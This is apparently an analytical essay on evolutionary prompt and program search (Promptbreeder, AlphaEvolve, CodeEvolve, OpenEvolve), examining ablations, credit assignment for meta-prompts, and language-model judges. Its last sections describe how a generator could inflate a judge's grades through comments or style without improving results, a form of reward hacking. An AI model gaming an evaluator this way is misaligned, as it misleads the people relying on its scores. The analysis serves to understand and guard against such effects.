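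Repeated contests help selection, but a new improvement can disappear before it spreads. Suppose a phrase worth one percentage point first appears in one of 50 otherwise identical units, and copies are exact. Each contest between a unit with the phrase and one without it then raises or lowers the number of units with the phrase by one. If the phrase has a 57 percent chance of winning each contest, it takes over the population only about a quarter of the time. Copies in Promptbreeder are less stable than this, because the model rewrites part of the winner each time.

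The same noise makes the success rates hard to interpret. If an offspring and its parent both have a true accuracy of 80 percent and are scored on separate batches, the offspring will score higher about 46 percent of the time. The best operator's 42 percent rate is close to what a change with no effect would achieve. The fair baseline could be lower, since luck has probably raised the recorded score of a parent that just won a contest. The rates may indicate which operators did less damage, but they do not measure how often an operator truly improved a prompt.

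### Did the rewritten instructions help?

Fernando and colleagues take the success rates as evidence that all the operators matter, including hyper-mutation. This evidence only partly supports the idea that the system learned how to improve its own prompts. Zero-order hyper-mutation, which had a success rate of 42 percent, does not use the unit's existing mutation-prompt. It generates a new one from the task description and a thinking-style, both supplied by people. First-order hyper-mutation, which revises what the search has already produced, had a success rate of 23 percent.

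The paper also lists the most successful mutation-prompts from a run on GSM8K. The best produced an improved task-prompt 24.13 percent of the time. Its text, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", is the human-written hyper-mutation instruction with one letter changed. The model had probably repeated the instruction instead of applying it.

All but one of the other entries also closely match text the researchers wrote. The third, which succeeded 16.2 percent of the time, is the starting prompt about the good teacher with a small grammatical change. The last two, "100 hints" and "A list of 100 hints", repeat text from the zero-order prompt operator and succeeded 4.3 and 3.4 percent of the time. The second entry, which has no close match, recommends breaking an instruction into separate simple sentences and succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

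The spread from 24.13 to 3.4 percent suggests that the choice of mutation-prompt affects the offspring. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the mutation-prompts acted on different task-prompts at different points in the run, and a weak task-prompt is easier to improve than a strong one.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, come closer to a test. They ran each version on the maths datasets with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations, and counted how often the reduced system scored higher than the full one at the same stage. Removing hyper-mutation or the worked-answer operator hurt performance in most cases. Starting with the plain task description instead of varied rewrites of it caused the largest loss. On GSM8K, the system did better when every unit began with the same mutation-prompt than when the starting mutation-prompts were chosen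 at random.

A population of 10 is a fifth of the usual size, small enough that chance can easily decide which prompts survive. The measure also records how often one version was ahead, but not by how much. These results support varied starting prompts more clearly than they support hyper-mutation.

Another ablation used ETHOS with a deliberately vague task description, "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6 percent, compared with 64.6 percent without the operator that infers an instruction from correct worked answers. This operator had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, but there the description already explained the task. On ETHOS, the model had to infer the task mainly from the worked answers.

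The researchers also removed several components together and then restored some of them:

| Version of the system on ETHOS with the vague description | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.6% |
| No worked-answer operator | 64.6% |
| No hyper-mutation, varied starting task-prompts or varied starting mutation-prompts | 68.7% |
| The same, with mutation during the run restored | 70.4% |
| The same, with varied starting mutation-prompts restored as well | 73.7% |

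If "mutation during the run" means hyper-mutation, as the order of the tests suggests, it added 1.7 points. Varied starting mutation-prompts added another 3.3, and varied starting task-prompts added the remaining 7.9. These gains could differ if the researchers restored the components in another order. In the order tested, starting variety contributed more than rewriting the mutation-prompts, and that variety drew on lists people supplied.

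The 17-point loss without the worked-answer operator shows that returned text can matter a great deal. The model's own wording may not be the reason, though, because the worked answers also bring facts about the task into the prompt. They include real questions from the training set, and the system keeps only answers that match the key.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have used Promptbreeder as a baseline, with newer models and other tasks. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with OPRO on five benchmarks. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Liang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six tasks with two models. The table gives average results, including those for a prompt that simply asks the model to reason step by step.

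| Comparison | Model that answers | Step-by-step request | OPRO | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 63.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 51.2 | 53.6 | 52.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 56.8 | 56.0 |

OPRO did slightly better than Promptbreeder each time, the reverse of the 2023 result. On Qwen3-8B, both methods did worse than the plain request. Promptbreeder was also the most expensive method that Liang and colleagues tested, averaging $6.28 with GPT-4o-mini and $10.44 with Qwen3-8B.

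None of these comparisons repeats the original experiment. Xiang and colleagues started with only five mutation-prompts and five thinking-styles so that the methods would cost similar amounts. Liang and colleagues searched for one prompt to serve several related tasks, whereas Promptbreeder's designers meant it to specialise in one. Some later versions may leave out Promptbreeder's distinctive feature, the evolution of the mutation-prompts. In *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), the baseline called PromptBreeder picks each mutation instruction at random from three fixed ones.

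Fernando and colleagues expected more capable models to make their approach more beneficial. Liang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5-Chat write the prompts while GPT-4o-mini still answered the questions. Using the stronger model to write prompts did not always improve the weaker model's answers. Promptbreeder's score rose from 78.6 to 80.5 percent on AQuA-RAT but fell from 46.6 to 36.3 percent on maths questions from the Chinese college entrance exam.

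Tao and colleagues tested the central idea more directly. In their system, SePO, the model that improves other prompts also improves its own instructions. SePO scores each version of those instructions by how much the resulting prompts raise accuracy, whereas Promptbreeder never gives its mutation-prompts their own score.

SePO averaged 76.38 percent over five benchmarks and five runs. Removing the stage in which it improves its own instructions lowered the average by 1.44 points, to 74.94 percent. Replacing the archive of earlier prompts with a search that always continued from the latest one lowered SePO's average by 3.74 points. Self-written instructions therefore helped, but less than keeping several lines of search open. Part of the 1.44-point gain may come from extra computation, because the version without self-improvement skipped a whole stage of search.

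Agents that modify their own code provide similar evidence. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which gains soon tapered off when the original agent made every change, but continued when improved agents could modify themselves. Changing an agent's working code alters far more than changing an instruction in a prompt.

### Text that selection leaves alone

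Fernando and colleagues print their best units in full, including much text unrelated to the questions. They note that when a unit includes worked examples, the examples largely determine its score and the task-prompts often "drift into nonsense".

Promptbreeder's best few-shot unit for AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, has the task-prompts "The mutant" and "mutant". One of its worked examples asks how many seashells three children found. The answer begins with "The mutantis chasing you!" and an explanation of which keys open doors and pick up items. It then adds the seashells and correctly gets 21.

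The word "mutant" probably came from the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT", which the system places at the end of its requests. The missing space before "is" suggests that the model read the task-prompt "The mutant" and continued it as if it were the start of a video game's instructions. The answer was right, so the system could store the whole text as a worked example and show it to the model before later questions. Promptbreeder scored 87.1 percent on AddSub with worked examples and 87.8 percent without them.

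Other high-scoring prompts contain text with a similarly traceable origin.

| Test | Text in the best task-prompts | Probable source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, maths problems | Requests for the history, impact and status of "[PROMPT1]" | A starting mutation-prompt | 93.7% |
| First Letter, a spelling task | The false heading about descending scores | The rank-and-index operator | 100% |
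| CommonsenseQA, general knowledge | A request to solve a "math word problem" | A mistake in the researchers' task description | 85.4% |

The researchers wrongly described the CommonsenseQA questions to the system as maths problems, and the search kept the error because it apparently did little harm.

Text is neutral if it changes the score too little for selection to keep it or remove it reliably. The calculation for batches of 100 shows why selection might not quickly eliminate a stray phrase that slightly lowers the score. Selection also acts on whole units. If a unit contains a worked example that raises accuracy by several points, everything else in the unit, including a sentence about escaping from a building, spreads with it.

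These examples look neutral, but nobody has shown that they are. A researcher could check by deleting the stray text and retesting the unit on enough questions to detect a small difference. If the true accuracies were 80 and 81 percent, the researcher would need about 5,200 questions for each version to rank the two correctly nine times in ten.

Strange text can also be useful. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) removed words from ordinary prompts and kept the cuts that improved performance. The resulting prompts often looked like gibberish but performed as well as or better than those found by other prompt-search methods. Cutting words from a well-known request to work something out step by step made it ungrammatical but raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5 to 86.7 percent. A reader therefore cannot tell just by looking at a prompt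 whether its odd parts affect the score.

Even neutral text can influence later prompts, because Promptbreeder shows the model lists of existing task-prompts and asks for more. The word "mutant" had nothing to do with arithmetic, yet it seems to have led the model to write about a video game.

### Derailment, attractors and the fixed test

Fernando and colleagues describe two dangers of letting a model work repeatedly on its own text. The text can drift further and further from the task, or the model can fall into an attractor, a kind of text that it keeps reproducing. They observed both when they fed a model's output straight back to it with no other context. Making the model's word choice more random helped it escape from attractors.

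Promptbreeder has several protections against this. The zero-order prompt operator starts again from the task description, so it can bring a population that has drifted off the subject back to it. The system counters attractors by varying the amount of randomness from unit to unit, and it can also put random characters in front of a prompt or lower the scores of units that closely resemble others. These measures did not keep every prompt on the subject. The best few-shot units contained nonsense, though they still answered most questions correctly.

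The researchers also note that Promptbreeder's self-reference is limited, because it can develop new ways to make variants but not to evaluate them. The evaluator uses the same answer key throughout, so mutation-prompts can't change how it marks answers, whereas they could if a language model acted as judge.

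## AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve: instructions the model writes for its own code search

In Promptbreeder, a model rewrites the instructions for changing other prompts. Two later systems, AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve, apply the same idea to programs. AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, and CodeEvolve is an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. In both, a language model writes meta-prompts, which are instructions and context for the model that generates programs. The evaluator runs only programs, so any score for a meta-prompt must come from the programs generated with it.

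### Meta-prompts in AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It can edit files up to hundreds of lines long and needs only thousands of samples, far fewer than FunSearch. The table lists the parts of a prompt that Novikov and colleagues describe.

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Earlier programs | The generator, apart from the starting program |
| Results and scores of those programs | The evaluator |
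| Instructions on how to propose an edit | People |
| Background, such as equations, code or research papers | People |
| Alternative wordings, which the system picks at random | People |
| Meta-prompts | A language model |

Novikov and colleagues explain meta-prompts in a single sentence. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and context, and these suggestions evolve much as the programs do, but in a separate database.

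The AlphaEvolve paper also includes a shortened example of a complete prompt, for a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt first tells the model to act as an expert software developer. It then gives an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current program with 0.624, and the rules for writing edits. The last part asks for a new idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". Nothing in the example is labeled as evolved, so a reader cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote that request.

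The most important detail Novikov and colleagues omit is how AlphaEvolve scores a meta-prompt. In their pseudocode for one round, the system draws programs, builds a prompt, generates an edit, evaluates the result and stores the new program with its scores. No step writes a meta-prompt or records which one led to the new program. They also give no example of an evolved meta-prompt, and they do not explain what the model reads when it writes one or how often it does so.

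AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication suggests how an instruction could shape a program, although people wrote the instruction in this case. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest integer or half-integer to ensure that the solution was exact, so the researchers asked in the prompt for algorithms whose numbers come out close to integers. One evolved program added a penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer. The request may have led to this penalty, but selection also favoured it, because a solution that rounding spoils scores badly.

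### The ablation without meta-prompts

Novikov and colleagues tested meta-prompts on one task, which was to find ways to multiply two matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Each method corresponds to splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, into simple parts, with one part per multiplication. The evaluator runs each evolved algorithm from several random starting points. It scores the algorithm on the smallest number of parts it reaches and the share of starts that reach that number.

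The researchers switched off one component of AlphaEvolve at a time and ran each version with three random seeds. They plotted performance, averaged over several matrix sizes, against the share of the compute budget used. The version without meta-prompts did worse than the full system. They call every component's contribution significant but give no figure for the gain from meta-prompts. They did not test removing meta-prompts on their second problem, how many spheres can touch a central one.

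Writing meta-prompts takes extra model calls, so comparing the versions at equal compute is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of programs. The comparison is fully fair only if the compute budget includes those calls, and Novikov and colleagues do not say whether it does. They also suggest that meta-prompts could beat a human prompter, but no version in the ablation had a person revising the instructions during the search.

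The result is evidence that meta-prompts helped on this task, but it does not show why. Switching them off removes advice written for the task and also makes the generator's instructions vary less between rounds. Variety alone could improve a search by making the generator less likely to keep proposing similar programs.

In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model rewrote programs in 150 chains of 300 steps, using 50 prompts and starting programs of three sizes. The median chain visited only about ten distinct program structures, and most changes swapped small elements within a few recurring templates. Prompts with similar meanings sometimes produced very different amounts of variety, so a meta-prompt could help because its wording happens to make the generator less repetitive, even if its advice is useless.

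Three controls would help distinguish these explanations. Each replaces the evolving meta-prompts with other text and leaves the rest of the search unchanged.

| Replacement text | What it preserves | What follows if the search does just as well |
|---|---|---|
| Random paraphrases of the human instructions | Changes in wording from round to round | Variety is enough to explain the gain |
| Frozen meta-prompts, taken from an earlier run on the same task | Advice about the task | The advice need not keep evolving during the search |
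| Meta-prompts that evolved on another task | The length, style and variety of model-written advice | The advice need not fit the task |

The paraphrases should be about as long as the meta-prompts and change as often. The test also needs many paraphrases, since a single one might produce unusually high or low variety by chance. Frozen meta-prompts carry over information from an earlier search, so a fair comparison would count the compute used in that search.

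### How CodeEvolve stores and rewrites prompts

In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) published their code and the details that are missing for AlphaEvolve. They have since revised the paper, and the later experiments mainly use Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model.

Each island in CodeEvolve has a population of programs and a population of prompts. The system records which prompt produced each program. It creates new programs in two ways:

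- In an exploitation step, it picks a program with a preference for high scores. The generator reads this program, the prompt that produced it and some of its ancestors, then writes a new version. The prompt stays the same.
- In an exploration step, it ignores scores and draws with equal chances. A language model reads the program and its prompt and writes a new prompt. The generator then writes a new program from the new prompt and the old program, without seeing the ancestors.

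In both cases the generator may also read a few other complete programs, called inspirations. Exploitation steps are more likely to draw high-scoring inspirations, while exploration steps draw them at random. By default, about 20 percent of steps are exploration at first. This share can rise to 50 percent when scores stop improving.

Exploitation chooses programs by rank. If rk(S) is the position of program S in a list from best to worst, the probability of choosing it is

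$$\Pr(S) = \frac{1/\mathrm{rk}(S)}{\sum_{S'} 1/\mathrm{rk}(S')}.$$

In a population of 40, the maximum in the 2025 experiments, the best program has a 23 percent chance of being selected and the worst has about a 0.6 percent chance.

A prompt's score is the score of the best program it has produced:

$$f_{\text{prompt}}(P) = \max_{S:\,P(S)=P} f_{\text{sol}}(S).$$

Here P(S) is the prompt that produced program S, and f_sol is the program's score. In the simplest version of CodeEvolve, a new prompt enters a full population only if it scores higher than the worst prompt there. Exploitation reuses a prompt because one of the programs it produced ranks highly, regardless of the prompt's own score.

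### An evolved prompt and the program it produced

Assumpção and colleagues publish a starting prompt and the best evolved prompt for packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting prompt describes the problem, the time and memory limits, the available software and the measures of success. The evolved prompt keeps almost all of this and adds eight families of methods to consider, from simulated annealing to known packing patterns. It also includes advice to put speed ahead of theoretical optimality and suggestions for several more software packages, including one for reinforcement learning.

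The best program starts with a roughly hexagonal arrangement of circles, improves it with standard optimisation methods and repeats this from ten starting points. This fits the prompt's advice to use hexagonal patterns and combine a quick geometric start with optimisation. However, the generator's comments cite "inspiration 2", another program it was given, as the source of the starting arrangement, the restarts and the choice of optimisation methods. Such comments can be wrong, but they suggest that some of the ideas came from that program instead of the evolved prompt.

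The program also departs from the prompt's recommendation to prefer methods that guarantee a valid starting arrangement. It shifts the first 25 circles at random and places the last one at random in the middle of the square, so circles can overlap until the optimiser separates them. CodeEvolve still gives the prompt the program's full score, regardless of which parts of its advice the generator used. Assumpção and colleagues leave it to future work to remove individual parts of a prompt and find out which are redundant or harmful.

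### Giving a prompt credit for its best program

One lucky program can make a poor prompt look good. Suppose, for example, that the generator writes five programs with each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Scores of its programs | Average | Best, which CodeEvolve uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84, 0.86, 0.85, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.41, 0.38, 0.91, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

CodeEvolve ranks B above A. Suppose B's best program, which scores 0.91, came from a parent that already scored 0.90, and the generator changed only one constant. CodeEvolve then credits B with gains that came from earlier prompts and programs. If the 0.91 program is the best on its island, exploitation will choose it more often than any other program and reuse B each time. Its descendants will keep B as their prompt until an exploration step replaces it.

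No later program can lower B's score, so prompts that the system uses often have an advantage. If the programs from every prompt had scores drawn from the same normal distribution, the best of five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 would average 1.87. A prompt with 20 programs would therefore usually outrank an equally good prompt with five.

Assumpção and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a prompt that could produce an excellent program is valuable even if some of its other programs are poor. This is reasonable in a search that needs only one outstanding result, but a single success is weak evidence of a prompt's potential. Suppose a good prompt has a 10 percent chance of producing an outstanding program on each attempt and a poor prompt has a 2 percent chance. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 41 percent for the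 good prompt and about 10 percent for the poor one. If the population contains one good prompt and 20 poor ones, about four in five of the prompts that have produced an outstanding program will, on average, be poor.

Other rules have their own biases. An average would rank A first, but it would also penalise a prompt that encourages risky ideas and occasionally leads to an exceptional result. Crediting a prompt only with the improvement over the parent would keep the parent's 0.90 from counting towards B's score, but it would favour prompts that happen to receive weak parents, because weak programs are easier to improve.

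*EvoX* (2026) applies a related rule to whole search strategies, which are pieces of code that choose the parents, the type of change and the inspirations. It judges each strategy by how effectively that strategy improves the best solution during the search. A strategy therefore gets no credit for a good program it inherited, but strategies that run early, when improvements are easier, have an advantage unless the system corrects for it.

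Meta-prompts are also harder to judge than programs. The evaluator scores a program directly, but the generator can produce a different program each time it uses the same meta-prompt, so reliably estimating a meta-prompt's value requires generating and evaluating many programs.

A misjudged meta-prompt can also affect many programs. In CodeEvolve's later experiments, between 405 and 1,256 prompts on each problem guided changes to at least two different parents. Two prompts whose best programs both score 0.91 have equal scores, even if one recommends simulated annealing and the other integer programming. If the generator follows such advice, the prompts carry information that the score doesn't, as Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts do.

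### Did CodeEvolve's prompts help?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Assumpção and colleagues tested meta-prompts and inspirations separately and together, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The effect of meta-prompts depended on the problem and on whether the generator was also given inspirations. When packing 32 circles into a square, using meta-prompts alone did worse than using neither, while using both did best. On a problem from mathematical analysis, meta-prompts alone did best, and adding inspirations made the results worse.

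Adding meta-prompts when inspirations were already on led to a better result or a faster search in all four problem instances. This is more encouraging than AlphaEvolve's evidence from a single task, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from useful advice or greater variety. Exploration with meta-prompts also changes which programs serve as parents.

The later ablations compare the full system with a simpler evolutionary search and with no evolution. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, the simpler search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. These differences cannot be attributed to meta-prompts, because the simpler search lacks several components. Another test separated exploitation from inspirations but did not isolate meta-prompts.

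Assumpção and colleagues also measured how often a new program beat its parent, using three runs on each of three problems. The problems were packing 32 circles, spacing 16 points evenly in the plane, and constructing a function that improves a bound in an autocorrelation inequality.

| Share of new programs that beat their parent | Circles | Points | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploitation steps | 41.7% | 30.8% | 22.0% |
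| All exploration steps | 26.4% | 23.0% | 35.4% |
| Reused prompts, first use | 50.3% | 32.9% | 41.4% |
| Reused prompts, later uses | 41.5% | 30.1% | 22.7% |
| Exploration, weakest quarter of parents | 42% | 44% | 59% |
| Exploration, strongest quarter of parents | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers conclude from the later uses that evolved prompts carry useful guidance from one program to another. The numbers fit this claim but are weak evidence for it, because the published algorithm reuses a prompt only in exploitation steps, and the rates for later uses are within a percentage point of the rates for all exploitation steps. The same parents might have improved just as often with the original human-written prompt, but the researchers did not test this.

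The drop after the first use could also occur even if a prompt remains equally useful. The system tends to reuse a prompt when its first program does well, so many reused prompts had a lucky first result. Later parents are also likely to be stronger, which leaves less room for improvement.

The researchers compared parents of similar quality because exploitation normally starts from much better programs. On the circle problem, exploitation improved 74 percent of the weakest quarter of parents, compared with 42 percent for exploration. On the autocorrelation problem, the figures were 64 and 59 percent. Exploitation, which keeps the old prompt, succeeded more often even with weak parents. Exploration also withholds the ancestors and uses random inspirations, so the new prompts may not be the reason it succeeded less often. A new prompt might also start a valuable line of programs occasionally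 despite rarely succeeding, which a success rate would not measure.

Differences between runs make small effects hard to detect. On the autocorrelation problem, the best results of three identical runs were 93.7, 87.5 and 88.6 percent of AlphaEvolve's published score. With only three runs of each version, a real gain of a few percent on such a problem could easily be hidden, or an apparent one could easily arise by chance. Results varied less on circle packing, where all three runs finished within 0.2 percent of AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve's ablation also used three runs, so its reliability depends on how much results on the matrix task vary between runs.

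### Prompt variation and feedback in Google's product

Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the service automatically varies its core instructions between generations to encourage diverse programs and keep the generator from repeating the same coding patterns. Google Cloud calls this one of the main ways the service explores widely.

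Google Cloud does not say that these variations come from evolved meta-prompts. The service could equally be choosing among alternatives that people wrote, as the 2025 system could. The generation settings in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* cover background text, the choice of models and how much of the program to show, but they include no switch for meta-prompts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists three critical components: a group of language models, a program database and a component that builds prompts. It does not list a separate prompt database, but the service may still have one, since a user guide need not describe every internal part.

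The ablation used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but since October 26, 2026, new experiments on the service have used Gemini 4 Argon by default. A stronger model might write better meta-prompts, or it might need them less, so the gain from 2025 may not carry over.

A customer's evaluator can also send written feedback, which Google Cloud calls insights, along with the scores, and the service automatically adds it to later prompts. One example is a message that a program became 3 percent slower on a large dataset. Google Cloud recommends specific, concise messages that the generator can act on, and no more than ten for each program.

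Insights written by ordinary code describe what happened when the program ran, whereas a meta-prompt can contain untested advice. Insights count as self-authored context if the evaluator asks a language model to write them or copies text that the generator placed in the program.

For each program, the service also stores an automatic summary, up to 1,000 characters long, of the changes the generator suggested. Google Cloud says that the generator can read the separate descriptions of individual files, but doesn't say whether it reads these summaries. If it does, a summary that describes an improvement missing from the code could still influence later programs, because the evaluator scores only the code.

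## OpenEvolve: a language model as judge of the programs

Some qualities of a program are hard to measure with ordinary code. Simplicity, for example, has no agreed formula. Novikov and colleagues therefore let AlphaEvolve grade such qualities with separate language model calls. The system can add these grades to the program's other scores or discard a program that fails a criterion. A language model in this role is a judge, and its grade is an auxiliary score, used alongside the evaluator's own scores.

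A wrong rejection does more damage than a wrong grade, because good test results can make up for a low grade, but a discarded program leaves no descendants. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of acceptable programs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a line of 20 successive improvements passes every time is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent. The generator can try again after a rejection, so wrong rejections usually just slow the search.

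Novikov and colleagues call this option LLM-generated feedback, but they describe only grades and rejections, with no comments for the generator to read. They did not test the option in their ablations.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, can return both grades and comments. Its language-model judge is an optional addition to the evaluators. The project appeared within a week of AlphaEvolve's paper, and its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (Hugging Face, May 20, 2025), lists the same main parts as AlphaEvolve.

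### From program to grade and comment

A user turns the judge on with a setting called `use_llm_feedback`, which is off by default in the code released in 2025. Each new program then goes through four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the program and returns its measurements. These usually include a `combined_score`, which OpenEvolve uses as the program's fitness.
2. OpenEvolve inserts the program's source code into a fixed prompt for the judge. The default prompt requests grades from 0 to 1 for readability, maintainability and efficiency, along with a brief explanation.
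3. The judge replies in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values.
4. OpenEvolve sorts the values by type. It treats numbers as measurements and stores everything else as artifacts, which are texts kept with the program.

A contributor proposed storing the non-numeric values in June 2025, and the released code does so. For example, a judge might reply:

```
{
  "readability": 0.8,
  "maintainability": 0.7,
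  "efficiency": 0.6,
  "reasoning": "Clear structure, but the inner loop repeats work."
}
```

The three numbers average 0.7, which can affect whether the program survives. The sentence about the inner loop does not change the program's score, but if OpenEvolve later picks the program as a parent, the generator reads the sentence before writing the next version.

The judge receives the source code but not the results of running it, so its efficiency grade is a guess based on the code, even if the evaluator has just timed the program. Its input also includes the generator's comments in the code, and a comment praising the program could raise the grade.

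Unless the user names separate models for judging, OpenEvolve uses the same models to write the programs and to grade them.

### When a grade overturns the evaluator's score

In the 2025 code, OpenEvolve replaces the combined score with a blend of 70 percent evaluator and 30 percent judge. If a is the evaluator's score, g is the judge's average grade and w is the judge's weight, the new score is

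$$F = (1-w)\,a + w\,g.$$

Suppose program A is more accurate than program B, but the judge prefers B.

| Program | Accuracy | Judge's grade | Combined score at w = 0.3 | Combined score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

B wins at a weight of 0.3, and A wins at 0.1. In general, the less accurate program wins when the judge's preference, multiplied by w, exceeds the difference in accuracy, multiplied by 1 − w. Solving for w gives

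$$w > \frac{a_A - a_B}{(a_A - a_B) + (g_B - g_A)} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.30} \approx 0.21.$$

OpenEvolve has a setting for the judge's weight, `llm_feedback_weight`, which defaults to 0.1. In the 2025 code, this setting scales the grades that OpenEvolve records separately but does not change the 70/30 blend. A user who set the weight to 0.1 and expected A to win would still see B survive. A code change proposed in February 2026 would replace the fixed numbers in the formula with this setting. Anyone comparing two OpenEvolve runs that use a judge therefore needs to know the formula in each version as well as the settings.

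Even with a weight of 0.1, the judge's grades can easily change the ranking late in a search, when the leading programs' scores may differ by very little. If two programs' scores differ by 0.002, a grade 0.018 higher puts the lower-scoring program ahead.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends giving a secondary measure so little weight that it only breaks ties. Its example is a program that plays matches:

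$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w \times \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}, \qquad w < 1.$$

One more win outweighs any number of points, because the second term stays below 1. The same reasoning limits how much weight a judge can have. If accuracy comes from 100 test questions, the smallest possible difference between two programs is 0.01, and the judge's weight in OpenEvolve's blend would have to stay below about 0.0099. If the score can vary continuously, as running time does, any positive weight could let the judge override the evaluator. To prevent this, the system would have to compare the evaluator's scores first and consult the judge only if they were equal.

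The judge still has some influence when its grade only breaks ties. OpenEvolve keeps one program in each cell of its MAP-Elites grid, and by default a new program must score higher than the current one to replace it. If the evaluator scores both programs equally, the older one normally stays. But if the grade has any positive weight, the new program can replace the older one by getting a higher grade from the judge.

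The weight also has little meaning unless both scores use similar scales. Google Cloud suggests rescaling scores, for instance to a range from 0 to 100, so that small differences stand out in the generator's prompt. If a user did this to the accuracies in the table but left the grades between 0 and 1, the judge's grades would have almost no effect, and A would win by 63.12 to 57.61 at a weight of 0.3.

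A system also needs a rule for judge replies it cannot read. If it skips the blend for those replies, program A keeps its full accuracy score of 0.90 and beats B's 0.784, although A would have lost with a readable reply.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that a search may raise one part of a weighted sum and neglect the rest. It recommends lowering that part's weight and allows for two or three trial runs to find suitable weights. When that part is a judge's grade, a person should also check the programs from each trial, because programs may get higher grades from the judge without being better.

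Another approach avoids the weighted sum. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that an evaluator can return several named scores for AlphaEvolve to optimise together. A search of this kind keeps a Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one score without doing worse on another. Both A and B would be on the frontier, since A is more accurate and B has the better grade.

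This removes the need to choose a weight, but the judge still has influence. A program with an accuracy of 0.10 would also stay on the frontier if the judge graded it higher than every other program.

### Why a model's number is not independent evidence

An accuracy of 0.82 comes from running the program, while a language model's grade of 0.70 comes only from text the model has read and what it learned in training, as does a model's summary of past attempts. The grade looks like a measurement when the two numbers are in the same table.

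The grade can still be useful evidence about readability, because training on human code and code reviews has probably taught the model what people find readable. It is weaker evidence that the generator was right, because when the same model generates and judges a program, one mistaken belief can produce both a comment praising the algorithm and a high grade for its efficiency.

Asking for more grades helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If each of k grades has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

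$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If σ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.6, averaging ten grades lowers the standard deviation only to 0.08, compared with about 0.03 if the errors were independent. Using models from different companies might lower the correlation, but those models have learned from much of the same text. Judges can also share biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Random errors in the judge's grades can also change how programs rank. Suppose two programs deserve the same grade, but each receives it with an independent error of 0.10. If one program is 0.03 more accurate, these errors will reverse their order about 31 percent of the time when the grade has a weight of 0.3, and about 3 percent of the time when it has a weight of 0.1. A lucky grade also stays with the program, because OpenEvolve stores the score and reuses it in later rounds.

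The judge therefore allows text that doesn't affect a program's accuracy, such as a comment, to determine which program has descendants. If two programs both have an accuracy of 0.90, a comment in one of them can still raise its grade by 0.10. When the grade has a weight of 0.3, this raises the program's combined score by 0.03, as much as a 0.043 increase in accuracy would.

The generator may also learn what the judge rewards. Google Cloud recommends returning the separate parts of a score to the generator so that it can reason about trade-offs. If one of those parts is a judge's grade, and earlier programs with more comments earned higher grades, the generator can respond by writing more comments. This can happen without any intent to deceive the judge, since selection favours well-graded programs anyway.

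### Comments from a judge and messages from a program

Artifacts can also come from ordinary software. In an example from OpenEvolve's documentation, an evaluator returns a performance score of 0.85, a correctness score of 1.0 and several artifacts. These include a warning about slow memory access, a report of an unused variable, and a model's comment that the code is correct but "could use better variable names".

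All three messages then appear in the generator's next prompt under the heading "Previous Execution Feedback", although the model's comment did not come from running the program. The comment has its own label, "LLM Feedback", so a generator could give it less weight, but no published test shows whether generators do.

| | Message from running or compiling the program | Comment from a judge |
|---|---|---|
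| Example | The compiler reports an unused variable | The code needs better variable names |
| Basis | An event that a person can reproduce | A model's reading of the code |
| Typical weakness | It may describe a symptom without the cause | It may name the wrong cause or a problem that does not exist |
| Can it contain the generator's own text? | Yes, if the program prints messages | Yes, if the judge repeats the program's comments |

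The advice about variable names also shows how grades and comments can reinforce each other. Better names do not make a program faster or more correct, so following the advice would not raise an ordinary evaluator's score, but it probably would raise the grade from a judge that scores readability. The same model could then recommend a change, write it as generator and reward it as judge, while the evaluator's score stays the same.

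That may be what the user wants if readable code is one of the goals. It becomes a problem if the judge mistakenly prefers, say, a fashionable but slower data structure. The evaluator would then have to lower the program's score enough to outweigh the judge's grade.

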